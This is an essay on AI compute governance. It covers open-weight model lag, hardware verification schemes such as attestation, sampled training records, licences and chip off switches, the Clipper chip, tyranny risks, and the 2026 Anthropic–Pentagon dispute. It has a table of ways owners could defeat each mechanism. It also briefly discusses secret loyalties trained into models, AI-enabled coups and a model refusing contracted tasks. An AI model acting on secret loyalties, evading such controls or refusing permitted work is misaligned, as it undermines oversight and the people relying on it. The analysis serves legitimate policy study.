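Some thresholds don't need to fall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is more than threefold a year. A regulator that wants early warning of the newest abilities, which is roughly the purpose of reporting laws, can therefore raise its threshold and ignore older models as they become cheap. That purpose doesn't require lowering the threshold, though a legislature might still do so after a frightening incident.

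The pressure to extend limits to smaller computers comes from trying to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely. A government with that aim has to regulate laboratories as well as data centres, and eventually home computers, as the ability comes to need less computing power. The critics' prediction that limits would spread is therefore a serious objection to a permanent halt, but a weak objection to requiring developers to report the biggest training runs.

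A temporary limit on large data centres might not have to spread to smaller computers. If hospitals and power companies needed two years to repair their software before a new kind of hacking tool became common, a limit that lasted two and a half years would be enough, and nobody would have to lower it afterwards. Advocates should name an end date, because a delay without one can turn into a permanent ban. This argument doesn't support MIRI's plan, which has no end date.

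### Models that anyone can download

Ordinary computers may be able to run a dangerous model long before they can train one, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. How soon this happens depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind private ones.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier in general ability since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it found earlier. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

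On hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading private ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched private models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a longer simulated attack on a company's network, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. The simulation had no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best private American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight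 models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

If a private model gains a dangerous ability in January, people may be able to download something similar between May and September. AISI stresses that publication is irreversible, since users can remove a model's safeguards and share copies that the developer can't take back. A limit on training introduced in October would come too late for that model. People could also still use the copies to train smaller models, which would make the ability even cheaper.

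Controls on training therefore have to work before a model's weights are published. A government could also forbid developers to publish the weights of models that fail certain safety tests. This would affect a handful of companies and wouldn't involve watching anyone's computer, although it would concentrate power as Howard fears. The rule would have to apply in China as well, since Z.ai and DeepSeek make some of the best open-weight models. The United States is not close to adopting such a rule. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models does not seem to cover open ones.

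Once a dangerous model is public, Bostrom's conditional argument for surveillance applies to private homes too. Based on the 2026 figures, this could happen within months, while falling training costs would take years to have the same effect.

### Building defences instead

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different response called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". He wants faster development of technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that don't depend on a central authority. For example, better computer security and cleaner indoor air protect people from hackers and germs without anyone having to identify the attackers.

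*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who can build or obtain AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore proposes that societies also adapt, by reducing the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread. Measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, this might mean prosecuting criminal gangs, repairing weak software and keeping backups that let doctors continue working. The paper presents adaptation as an addition to controls on AI, and two of its co-authors, Heim and Anderljung, are also prominent advocates of compute governance.

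Adaptation can reduce the need for limits to spread. If hospitals can withstand the attacks that a certain model makes possible, a government has no reason to restrict smaller and smaller machines to control it. It can concentrate on newer abilities instead. AISI similarly says that the delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders who can use the best private models time to find and repair weaknesses. Limits and defences can therefore support each other, if people use the extra months to make the repairs.

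Open-weight models can also help with defence. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

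Scher and colleagues support building defences but don't think they will be enough. They say some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always cost less than the protection against them. Even where defence eventually wins, there may be a dangerous period when AI can carry out attacks but people haven't yet secured all the vulnerable systems. Superintelligence might also invent weapons or forms of manipulation that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

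That confidence seems too high for a claim about technologies that don't exist yet, but the worry is reasonable. It is more persuasive for biology than for hacking, because a company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. But controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers could still help against germs, whereas an attack that needed only a downloaded model and an internet connection would involve no similar suppliers to control. If defences against that attack also failed, the pressure to monitor ordinary computers would be hard to resist.

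## Can compliance be checked without exposing what users do?

Even if controls on AI never reached home computers, somebody would have to check what happens in data centres, where companies, hospitals and ordinary people do a lot of private work. Supporters of controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades without watching the public. Critics think the comparison hides the main drawback. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and reactors and ignore everybody who uses the power. An AI chip is a general-purpose machine that can forecast the weather, edit a film or train a model, so a government that wants to know whether people are using chips dangerously has to find out what they are doing with them.

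In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a language model), Shavit (2023) uses a comparison with nuclear technology to argue for controls. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and bomb material, and he credits inspections with helping to keep nuclear weapons to nine countries. But he admits that training a model for social benefit looks the same from outside as training one for crime, because the hardware is identical and only the code and data differ. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they have no comparable way to measure how dangerous a calculation is. At least one specialist spent months looking for a way to identify the dangerous computing jobs while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

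This objection is hard to answer if a rule governs what people may do with AI. But many of the proposed rules depend on size, such as the number of operations or chips a training run used. Size is more like enrichment, since someone could in principle measure it without learning what the job was for. Engineers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware (built-in software) or its server that report on, prove or limit how the chip is used. The more careful designs are meant to prove one narrow fact about a job and hide everything else.

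### Signed statements from a chip

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argues that controls on chips require neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. The user would make a claim about a job, such as how much computing it took, and the chip would supply the evidence through attestation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how this could work:

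1. The chip creates two linked keys. It publishes one and keeps the other where even its owner cannot read it.
2. Meters in the chip count something relevant, such as operations or clock cycles.
3. A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed area that the machine's owner can't look into or alter, collects the readings.
4. The chip signs the readings with its private key.
5. The regulator uses the published key to confirm that the readings came from that chip and that nobody has changed them.

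The regulator learns a number and which chip produced it, but not the code, the data or the model. Running work inside such sealed areas, known as confidential computing, could also improve audits. An auditor could test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer would never see the test questions, so it couldn't train the model to pass them.

Much of this technology is already in everyday use. According to CNAS, Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres, and iPhones use similar features to block unauthorised apps. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory, and the chip can sign a report about its software. But companies mostly built these features to protect a customer's data from outsiders, including the cloud company that owns the machine. A regulator would need them to work against the owner, who can tamper with the chip in a laboratory. Users can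 also reset the counters in today's chips, because the counters are meant to help engineers find faults.

Frontier training also uses many chips at once. Ansari reports that confidential computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several of them, although Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would. Even with that problem solved, an accurate reading from one chip wouldn't show a regulator what the others were doing, so a developer could submit accurate records for half of its machines and leave out the rest.

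### Training records that inspectors can sample

Shavit designed his system to catch that kind of concealment. It is the same paper from which Howard took the warning about policing personal computers, and it deliberately leaves those out. The steps are:

1. At random moments, the firmware in each chip copies whatever piece of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip stores a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the copy but nobody can turn back into the weights.
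2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors get only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They examine each one in person, check its serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights.
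5. Both sides take the transcript to a set of computers that they trust and that has no outside connection. They rerun short stretches of the training and see whether the results roughly match.
6. A program on the same computers checks whether the run broke the rule, and the inspectors see only the answer.

Inspectors can get away with examining a small sample because a large run leaves traces on many chips. If a fraction *q* of a company's chips hold evidence of an illegal run, the chance that inspectors miss all of it after checking *s* random chips is:

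(1 − *q*)ˢ

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations, and a company with 100,000 H100s reaches it and then does the same amount again in a month. Only the second half leaves incriminating records, since the company could legally have stopped after the first. That half needs at least 3,800 chips running at full speed. If each chip saves a record every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 3,800 will have at least one by the end of the month, so *q* is about 3.6 per cent. Checking 63 chips would then be enough:

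(1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 0.1

The inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of catching the company by examining fewer than 800 of its 100,000 chips a year. Shavit estimated that monitoring the whole world would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232 inspectors could do that, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. But the number of checks rises quickly as the limit falls, and at 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, the same calculation gives ten times as many.

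Inspectors would learn who owned each chip and whether a training run had broken the rule, without seeing the data or the model. But the scheme would still reduce the privacy of people nobody suspects. A developer would have to keep a transcript of every training job on a sampled chip, however small, because inspectors can't otherwise tell a small job from part of a large one. On rented chips, somebody would have to store customers' training data for months, even though the customers might prefer to delete it, and the stored data could leak or be demanded by a court.

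It isn't clear that the system would work, either. Other researchers have found ways to fake transcripts that pass earlier versions of the test, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work. A more basic problem is that people also use AI chips for climate models and other jobs that have no weights to copy, and he knows of no straightforward way to tell these from training. He would exempt some chips, so inspectors could vouch only for the ones an owner let them monitor. This concedes much of the critics' objection, because a company hiding a training run would want to use the exempt chips, and inspectors could rule that out only by learning what those chips were doing.

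### Recognising training from the outside

Cloud companies could use workload classification to check their customers' claims. A large training run can be recognized because it tends to use thousands of chips at a steady, nearly full load, with regular patterns of traffic between them. A report that names only the type of job reveals much less than a transcript would. But unlike attestation, which requires the customer to take part, a cloud company can carry out classification without the customer's help or even knowledge.

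People can disguise their work by adding pointless calculations or splitting it up. A RAND analysis that Ansari cites found that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Electricity readings are even cruder. Ansari found no published study of how often a regulator using them would mistake a weather simulation or a bank's financial model for AI training, and a regulator ought to know that error rate before acting on the readings.

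Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the better ones, so much of the training consists of inference. If regulators could no longer tell the two apart by outward signs, they would have to look at the code or the data.

Chips can detect some kinds of computation. Nvidia once used firmware to slow down cryptocurrency mining on certain graphics cards, as Shavit notes, although miners eventually found ways round it. AI training would be harder to detect because mining repeats one fixed calculation, while training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which many scientists also use these chips to do. A similar filter would therefore either miss some training or interfere with a lot of science.

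### Limits on the links between chips

Some engineers would limit how many chips can work together on a job, so that no one has to check what the job is for. In a 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. In another version, each chip would check the cryptographic identity of every chip it connected to and enforce a limit on the number of chips, which only a regulator could change.

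A limit on linking chips is unusually good for privacy. The chip has to detect what it is connected to, but nobody has to see the data, and the owner doesn't have to report anything. The limit doesn't distinguish between uses, however, so a university running a climate model on 5,000 linked chips would hit it just as an AI company would. To get an exemption, the university would have to explain its work to the regulator and so lose some of that privacy.

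Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, and in one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines compared results only about every 38 minutes. These models are far below the frontier, but the fixed set would have to prevent this kind of training. O'Gara and colleagues add that a cheat might not need to break into every chip, since a few compromised ones could pass combined results between groups meant to be separate. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training without affecting other large computing jobs.

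Chips in big clusters fail often, so a group of chips set up to work only with each other needs a way to admit replacements. Someone can abuse any such procedure to add extra chips.

### Licences and off switches

A licence works rather like credit on a prepaid phone:

1. A regulator signs a digital licence that allows one particular chip to do a set amount of computing.
2. The chip checks the signature against a key that its maker stored in memory nobody can alter. Each licence carries the chip's identity and a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice or copy it to another chip.
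3. A meter counts the work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives.

In RAND's version, the chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already charges some customers for licences that unlock features of processors they have bought. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents a minimal design and estimates that a firmware update could let existing AI chips with the right security features support licences within a year. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat such firmware. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips instead, each of which would check for a licence. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up half of 1 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the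 H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add protection against common attacks.

Of these mechanisms, licensing gives officials the most power, although it is among those that disclose the least. A licence need not reveal anything about a job, and the regulator would learn only roughly how much computing each chip did, from how often its owner asked for more. The risk to liberty comes from the conditions that a regulator could attach. CNAS suggests that licences would be useful against users who refuse to take part in a legally required check. That makes sense as enforcement, but it also means that a user who values privacy can't decline to make a claim. A regulator who can stop the chips can ask for the number of operations this year and the training data next year, and a company with billions of dollars of hardware will probably answer.

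One way to reduce that power is to divide it among governments. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a mechanism in AI chips to enforce rules agreed by several governments. An extra processor in a sealed case would inspect everything that went into and out of the chip, and the design would be public so that all sides could look for backdoors. Licences could require approval from a majority of the governments. This would make it harder for one country to switch off another's chips, but it wouldn't protect a dissident if his own government and its allies all wanted to switch off his chips. Ansari reports that the designers now doubt that fully automatic checking inside the chip is feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

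### Readiness and tampering

Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-step scale: usable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. "In need of research" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The table lists these ratings, which date from April 2026, and what each mechanism would disclose.

| Mechanism | What an outsider learns | Readiness | Physical inspection | How a determined owner might defeat it |
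|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements | The fact claimed, and which chip supports it | Near-term using commercial features; in need of research against serious cheats | Needed to detect tampering | Steal a chip's key, or leave some chips out |
| Sampled training records | Who owns the chips, and whether a run broke the rule | In need of research | Essential | Fake a transcript, or use unregistered chips |
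| Workload classification | The type of job | Usable now if operators cooperate | Not needed | Disguise or split the job |
| Limits on links | The size of the linked group | Speculative in chips; near-term using outside equipment | Needed to check the wiring | Train over slow connections |
| Licences | Roughly how much each chip does | In need of research | Needed to detect tampering | Disable the meter or the part that stops the chip |

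In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls. More than two years later, Ansari reported that there were still no working prototypes of secure meters. The estimate assumed that chip companies would do the work, but they have had little reason to. The attestation in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is probably the closest thing to a secure meter in commercial use, but it doesn't prove how much training anyone did.

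How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who wants to break it. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly try to exploit software bugs, and current techniques can stop many of those attacks. A well-funded criminal group could buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. Some governments have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it. Even they could hardly do this to thousands of chips one by one, so Ansari worries more about a government inserting a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

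Engineers therefore tend to aim for chips that show signs of tampering rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues list fairly extreme alternatives, including cases that erase the chip's keys when someone opens them and materials that make the chip shatter. False alarms would be expensive. If one chip in 100,000 raised a false alarm each day, a company with 100,000 chips would lose an average of one working chip a day. Tamper-evident seals are cheaper and safer, but they work only if someone inspects them. Most mechanisms meant to replace intrusive inspections would therefore still need inspectors in the building, as the MIRI treaty would.

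### The Clipper chip

The American government has tried to put a control into commercial chips before, and it went badly. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and officials with legal authority to tap a call could combine the halves and listen. Companies did not have to use Clipper, but the administration planned to use export controls to push manufacturers into installing it, according to Discourse Magazine.

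Each call encrypted with the Clipper chip carried a block of data that officials needed to find the right key. To stop people from removing this block, the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a test. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the test relied on a 16-bit checksum. This has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. On a related device, this took well under an hour on average. The user could then use the government's strong encryption while preventing officials from finding the key. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the scheme was defunct by 1996.

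The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users stop officials from listening to their calls, but it didn't let anyone listen to other people's. Opponents of controls on AI chips nevertheless often cite Clipper as proof that hackers will exploit any access built for the government. The stored keys were a real danger to privacy, since a thief or a corrupt official who obtained them could have listened to everyone, but the scheme collapsed before anybody is known to have done that. Clipper is therefore evidence that users may evade such controls, as well as that the controls may enable too much surveillance.

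A location check is very different from Clipper on privacy, because it gives nobody access to what the chip is computing. It could fail in a similar way, if smugglers found a cheap method of faking a chip's signature. It could also fail commercially. Clipper's potential customers could choose encryption without a government key, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, treats the episode as a warning that built-in enforcement could damage the reputation of American chips abroad.

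A workload monitor is closer to Clipper, but how close depends on what it reports. If it reports only that a job looks like training, it reveals far less than a recording of a telephone call. But it is more worrying in one way, because Clipper's designers fixed its function in the hardware, whereas a company can change an AI chip's firmware after selling it. An update could make the monitor report much more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips should accept only updates that several countries have approved, and that the monitoring code should be public. These measures would help against secret changes, but they would not stop a legislature from openly expanding what the monitor does, which is how function creep often happens.

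A kill switch poses a different danger from Clipper's, since officials with the Clipper keys could listen to a call but couldn't cut it off. NVIDIA is right that such a switch creates a single point of failure, particularly for chips that hospitals or air-traffic controllers depend on. Under a licence system, a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could hand out free licences, which would defeat the controls but keep everyone's chips running. To turn chips off, an attacker would have to stop new licences from arriving, perhaps by knocking out the office that issues them. Licences that lasted several months would give owners time to recover from such an attack, but would also give a cheat several months of computing before anyone could stop him.

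CNAS (2024) draws a more favourable comparison with the Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's phones and laptops. It blocks unauthorised software and makes a stolen phone less useful, and customers seem content with it. This shows that hardware can enforce rules without a backdoor. But the Secure Enclave mainly protects owners from thieves, and an owner who dislikes Apple's rules can buy another phone. The proposed mechanisms would enforce a government's rules against the owner, and if they worked as intended, the owner could not avoid those rules by buying a different chip.

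Civil-liberties organisations campaigned hard against Clipper, but they seem to have said very little about attestation, training records or licences for AI chips. Most of the detailed privacy analysis comes from people who want the mechanisms developed, and one of the most prominent objections comes from Nvidia, which sells chips. O'Gara and colleagues take the danger seriously and propose limits much like those of Sastry and his co-authors. They also want owners to know about and agree to anything a chip discloses. They argue that it is unclear how much the mechanisms would add to the surveillance tools authoritarian governments already have, such as facial recognition and internet censorship. That is plausible for China, but less reassuring in a democracy that has so far chosen not to build those tools.

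### Which checks can stay private

Governments can already check a good deal without learning what anyone is computing. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips, look at how they are connected and compare serial numbers with sales records. A server can confirm roughly where a chip is, and a chip can prove its identity and the version of its firmware. Cloud companies' billing records show the most computing that any customer could have done. These checks are probably enough to enforce a law that makes a few large companies report their biggest training runs, because the companies are well known and lying would be risky.

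A company that wants to prove more can already do so in part, for example by letting an auditor run a small test inside a sealed part of a single chip. Nobody can yet privately prove to a rival who expects cheating how much total computing a frontier training run used, or prove that no secret run took place on other machines. A treaty between the United States and China would need those two checks most. Until such proofs are possible, the two governments would have to either accept weaker assurance or let foreign inspectors see code and data, as MIRI's draft does. Shavit's trusted computers might eventually remove the need for that choice, but only for rules about how a model is trained.

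Rules about how people use a finished model are much harder to check privately. A sealed program could examine every request to a chatbot and report only the forbidden ones, so that no official read the rest. But the program would still search everyone's conversations, and a person would have to read whatever it flagged to find out whether the flag was a mistake. For rules of this kind, the critics' point about uranium is right, because the authorities would have to watch the users.

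## Do controls or their absence carry the greater risk of tyranny?

Even a perfectly private check on chips could help a dictator if the people who ran it could also decide who was allowed to use AI. Critics of compute governance fear that a government with that power would use it against its opponents. Many supporters fear that without controls, AI will let a handful of executives or officials rule without anyone's consent. Both groups could be right, so it matters which danger is more likely and which would be harder to undo.

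### Ruling without other people's help

Every dictator so far has needed many people to obey him, and sometimes they refuse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives two examples in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). East German border guards refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989, and the regime collapsed. When the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's equipment showed five incoming American missiles, he judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting it.

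*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, so someone seizing power would not need to persuade them. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would carry it into every army and ministry that used them. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had only much weaker AI.

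Regulation could reduce or increase these dangers. An outside audit might find a secret loyalty before a model reached the army. But a licensing scheme of the kind Howard fears would create the exclusive access the paper warns about.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, add that a state can endanger liberty by being too weak as well as too strong. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think freedom lasts only while the state and society keep each other in check. AI could push a country out of this corridor by letting officials watch and control everyone, or by making private groups so powerful that the government could no longer enforce the law against them. People under a company or gang that the courts can't restrain aren't free either, so a policy that weakens the state doesn't necessarily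 protect liberty.

### One to ten people

Scher and colleagues, on MIRI's treaty team, make a similar comparison in response to the charge that their plan is authoritarian. They admit that officials could abuse its centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, but think the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". On that course, a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might control it. If the owners could steer it, they might gain such an economic and military advantage that nobody could ever remove them. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would give the world time to set up institutions to prevent this.

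The figure of one to ten is a guess, but it's a reasonable description of how many people could give the final order inside one company. The rest of the reply makes three assumptions: that superintelligence is near, that its owners could steer it, and that a halt would hold. The risk of tyranny that a halt would remove is roughly the product of four probabilities:

(someone builds superintelligence soon) × (its owners can steer it) × (they use it to seize permanent power) × (the halt would have prevented this)

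Multiplying invented values of 50, 40, 25 and 50 per cent gives 2.5 per cent. The halt would then reduce the overall risk of tyranny only if its own controls added less than 2.5 percentage points. The lock-in argument requires this calculation, but nobody has good values for it.

The second assumption is a particular problem for MIRI, which doesn't think developers are on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. If the chance that owners can steer superintelligence is 5 per cent instead of 40, the product falls to about 0.3 per cent. People who are confident that superintelligence would escape everyone's control have little reason to fear that its owners would use it to rule. They can still support a halt because they expect extinction without one, but they are accepting some risk of tyranny in exchange. The claim that a halt also reduces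 the risk of tyranny is more persuasive from someone who thinks alignment will probably work.

The timing of superintelligence matters because the burdens of a halt start immediately. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI automating its own research run from 2028 to 2033. If those dates are decades too early, people would live with the chip registers and research bans for decades before the treaty prevented anything.

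Patel questions whether only one to ten people would be in control. He expects many competing companies at every level of the industry, but he accepts that if a single organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it shouldn't be a private company. Open-weight models trail the leading models by a few months, which supports his view for now. That gap would be less reassuring if AI systems started to improve themselves so fast that a few months' lead became decisive.

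The treaty could also fail in a way that made things worse. It would leave the world's AI chips running in registered buildings, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke it might build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to react. Destroying the chips and their factories might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues rejected this as too costly. They also expect that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might consider cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. One to ten officials who already commanded an army would then control it, rather than one to ten executives.

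A halt would also do little about the AI that governments can use today. Patel estimates what it would cost to have a cheap existing model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. He assumes 1,000 tokens per frame (a token is a small piece of text or image) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens:

100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames a year × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $31.5 billion a year

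That is about $90 per American, less than the $140 Bostrom imagined for his neck cameras. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold a year, which would bring the bill to about $30 million after three years. His estimate leaves out storage and the model's written output, and the government would still need access to cameras owned by shops and homeowners. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, cost won't prevent this kind of surveillance for long. Neither MIRI's treaty nor the laws on reporting large training runs would stop an American agency from trying it.

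### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the American government publicly disputed who decides how the state may use AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

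Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons the day before the department's deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, so he thought a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

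The department said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The department objected to a supplier having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the military's refusal is understandable.

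On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

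Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a contract. By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

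The government had acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each action in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge involving a 2010 law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. The government's entire case against Anthropic was a four-page memo. By the time Lin ruled, the department had largely dropped its claim that the company had a backdoor into deployed models. Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a deployed model or see what the military typed into it, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded its authority under the 2010 law.

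A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a 2018 supply-chain law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the designation. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks its contract allowed. At the hearing in May, one of them, Neomi Rao, had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, so Anthropic differed from other developers mainly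 in that the department distrusted it.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply-chain risk, since saboteurs usually hide their intentions.

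The dispute had not ended by late November. The department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to Anthropic's request, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

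The designation hurt Anthropic but did not destroy it, though a smaller firm might have given in. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

### Governments' leverage over AI companies

Patel, who joined a brief supporting Anthropic, nevertheless thinks the department had every right to stop buying Claude. He asks readers to imagine that Elon Musk sold the military access to his Starlink satellites but reserved the right to cut it off during any war that Congress hadn't authorised. No army could accept that condition, reasonable as it might sound, because the supplier would hold a kill switch over equipment the army depended on. Patel objects that the government then tried to ruin Anthropic for refusing its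 terms.

He argues that governments have far more leverage over AI companies than most people realised. The federal government influences permits for the power stations that data centres need and enforces competition law. It also has large contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money, and could quietly require them to drop Anthropic as a condition of those contracts. A court that could strike down a public order could do much less about a permit that takes two years longer than usual.

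Patel concludes that AI safety regulation would give the state another weapon. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could define them however it wanted. Officials could call a model manipulative for criticising their tariffs. They could also ban a model that refused to help with mass surveillance, claiming that it posed an autonomy risk.

This is a good argument against giving a regulator discretion to approve or forbid models. It's weaker against California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe in numbers and doesn't let officials withhold approval of a model. The European Commission's power to withdraw models that pose "systemic risk" is closer to what Patel fears. Patel admits that he can't think of a regulatory system that wouldn't tempt a power-hungry leader, and that having no regulation is unrealistic. He would ban specific destructive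 uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of AI.

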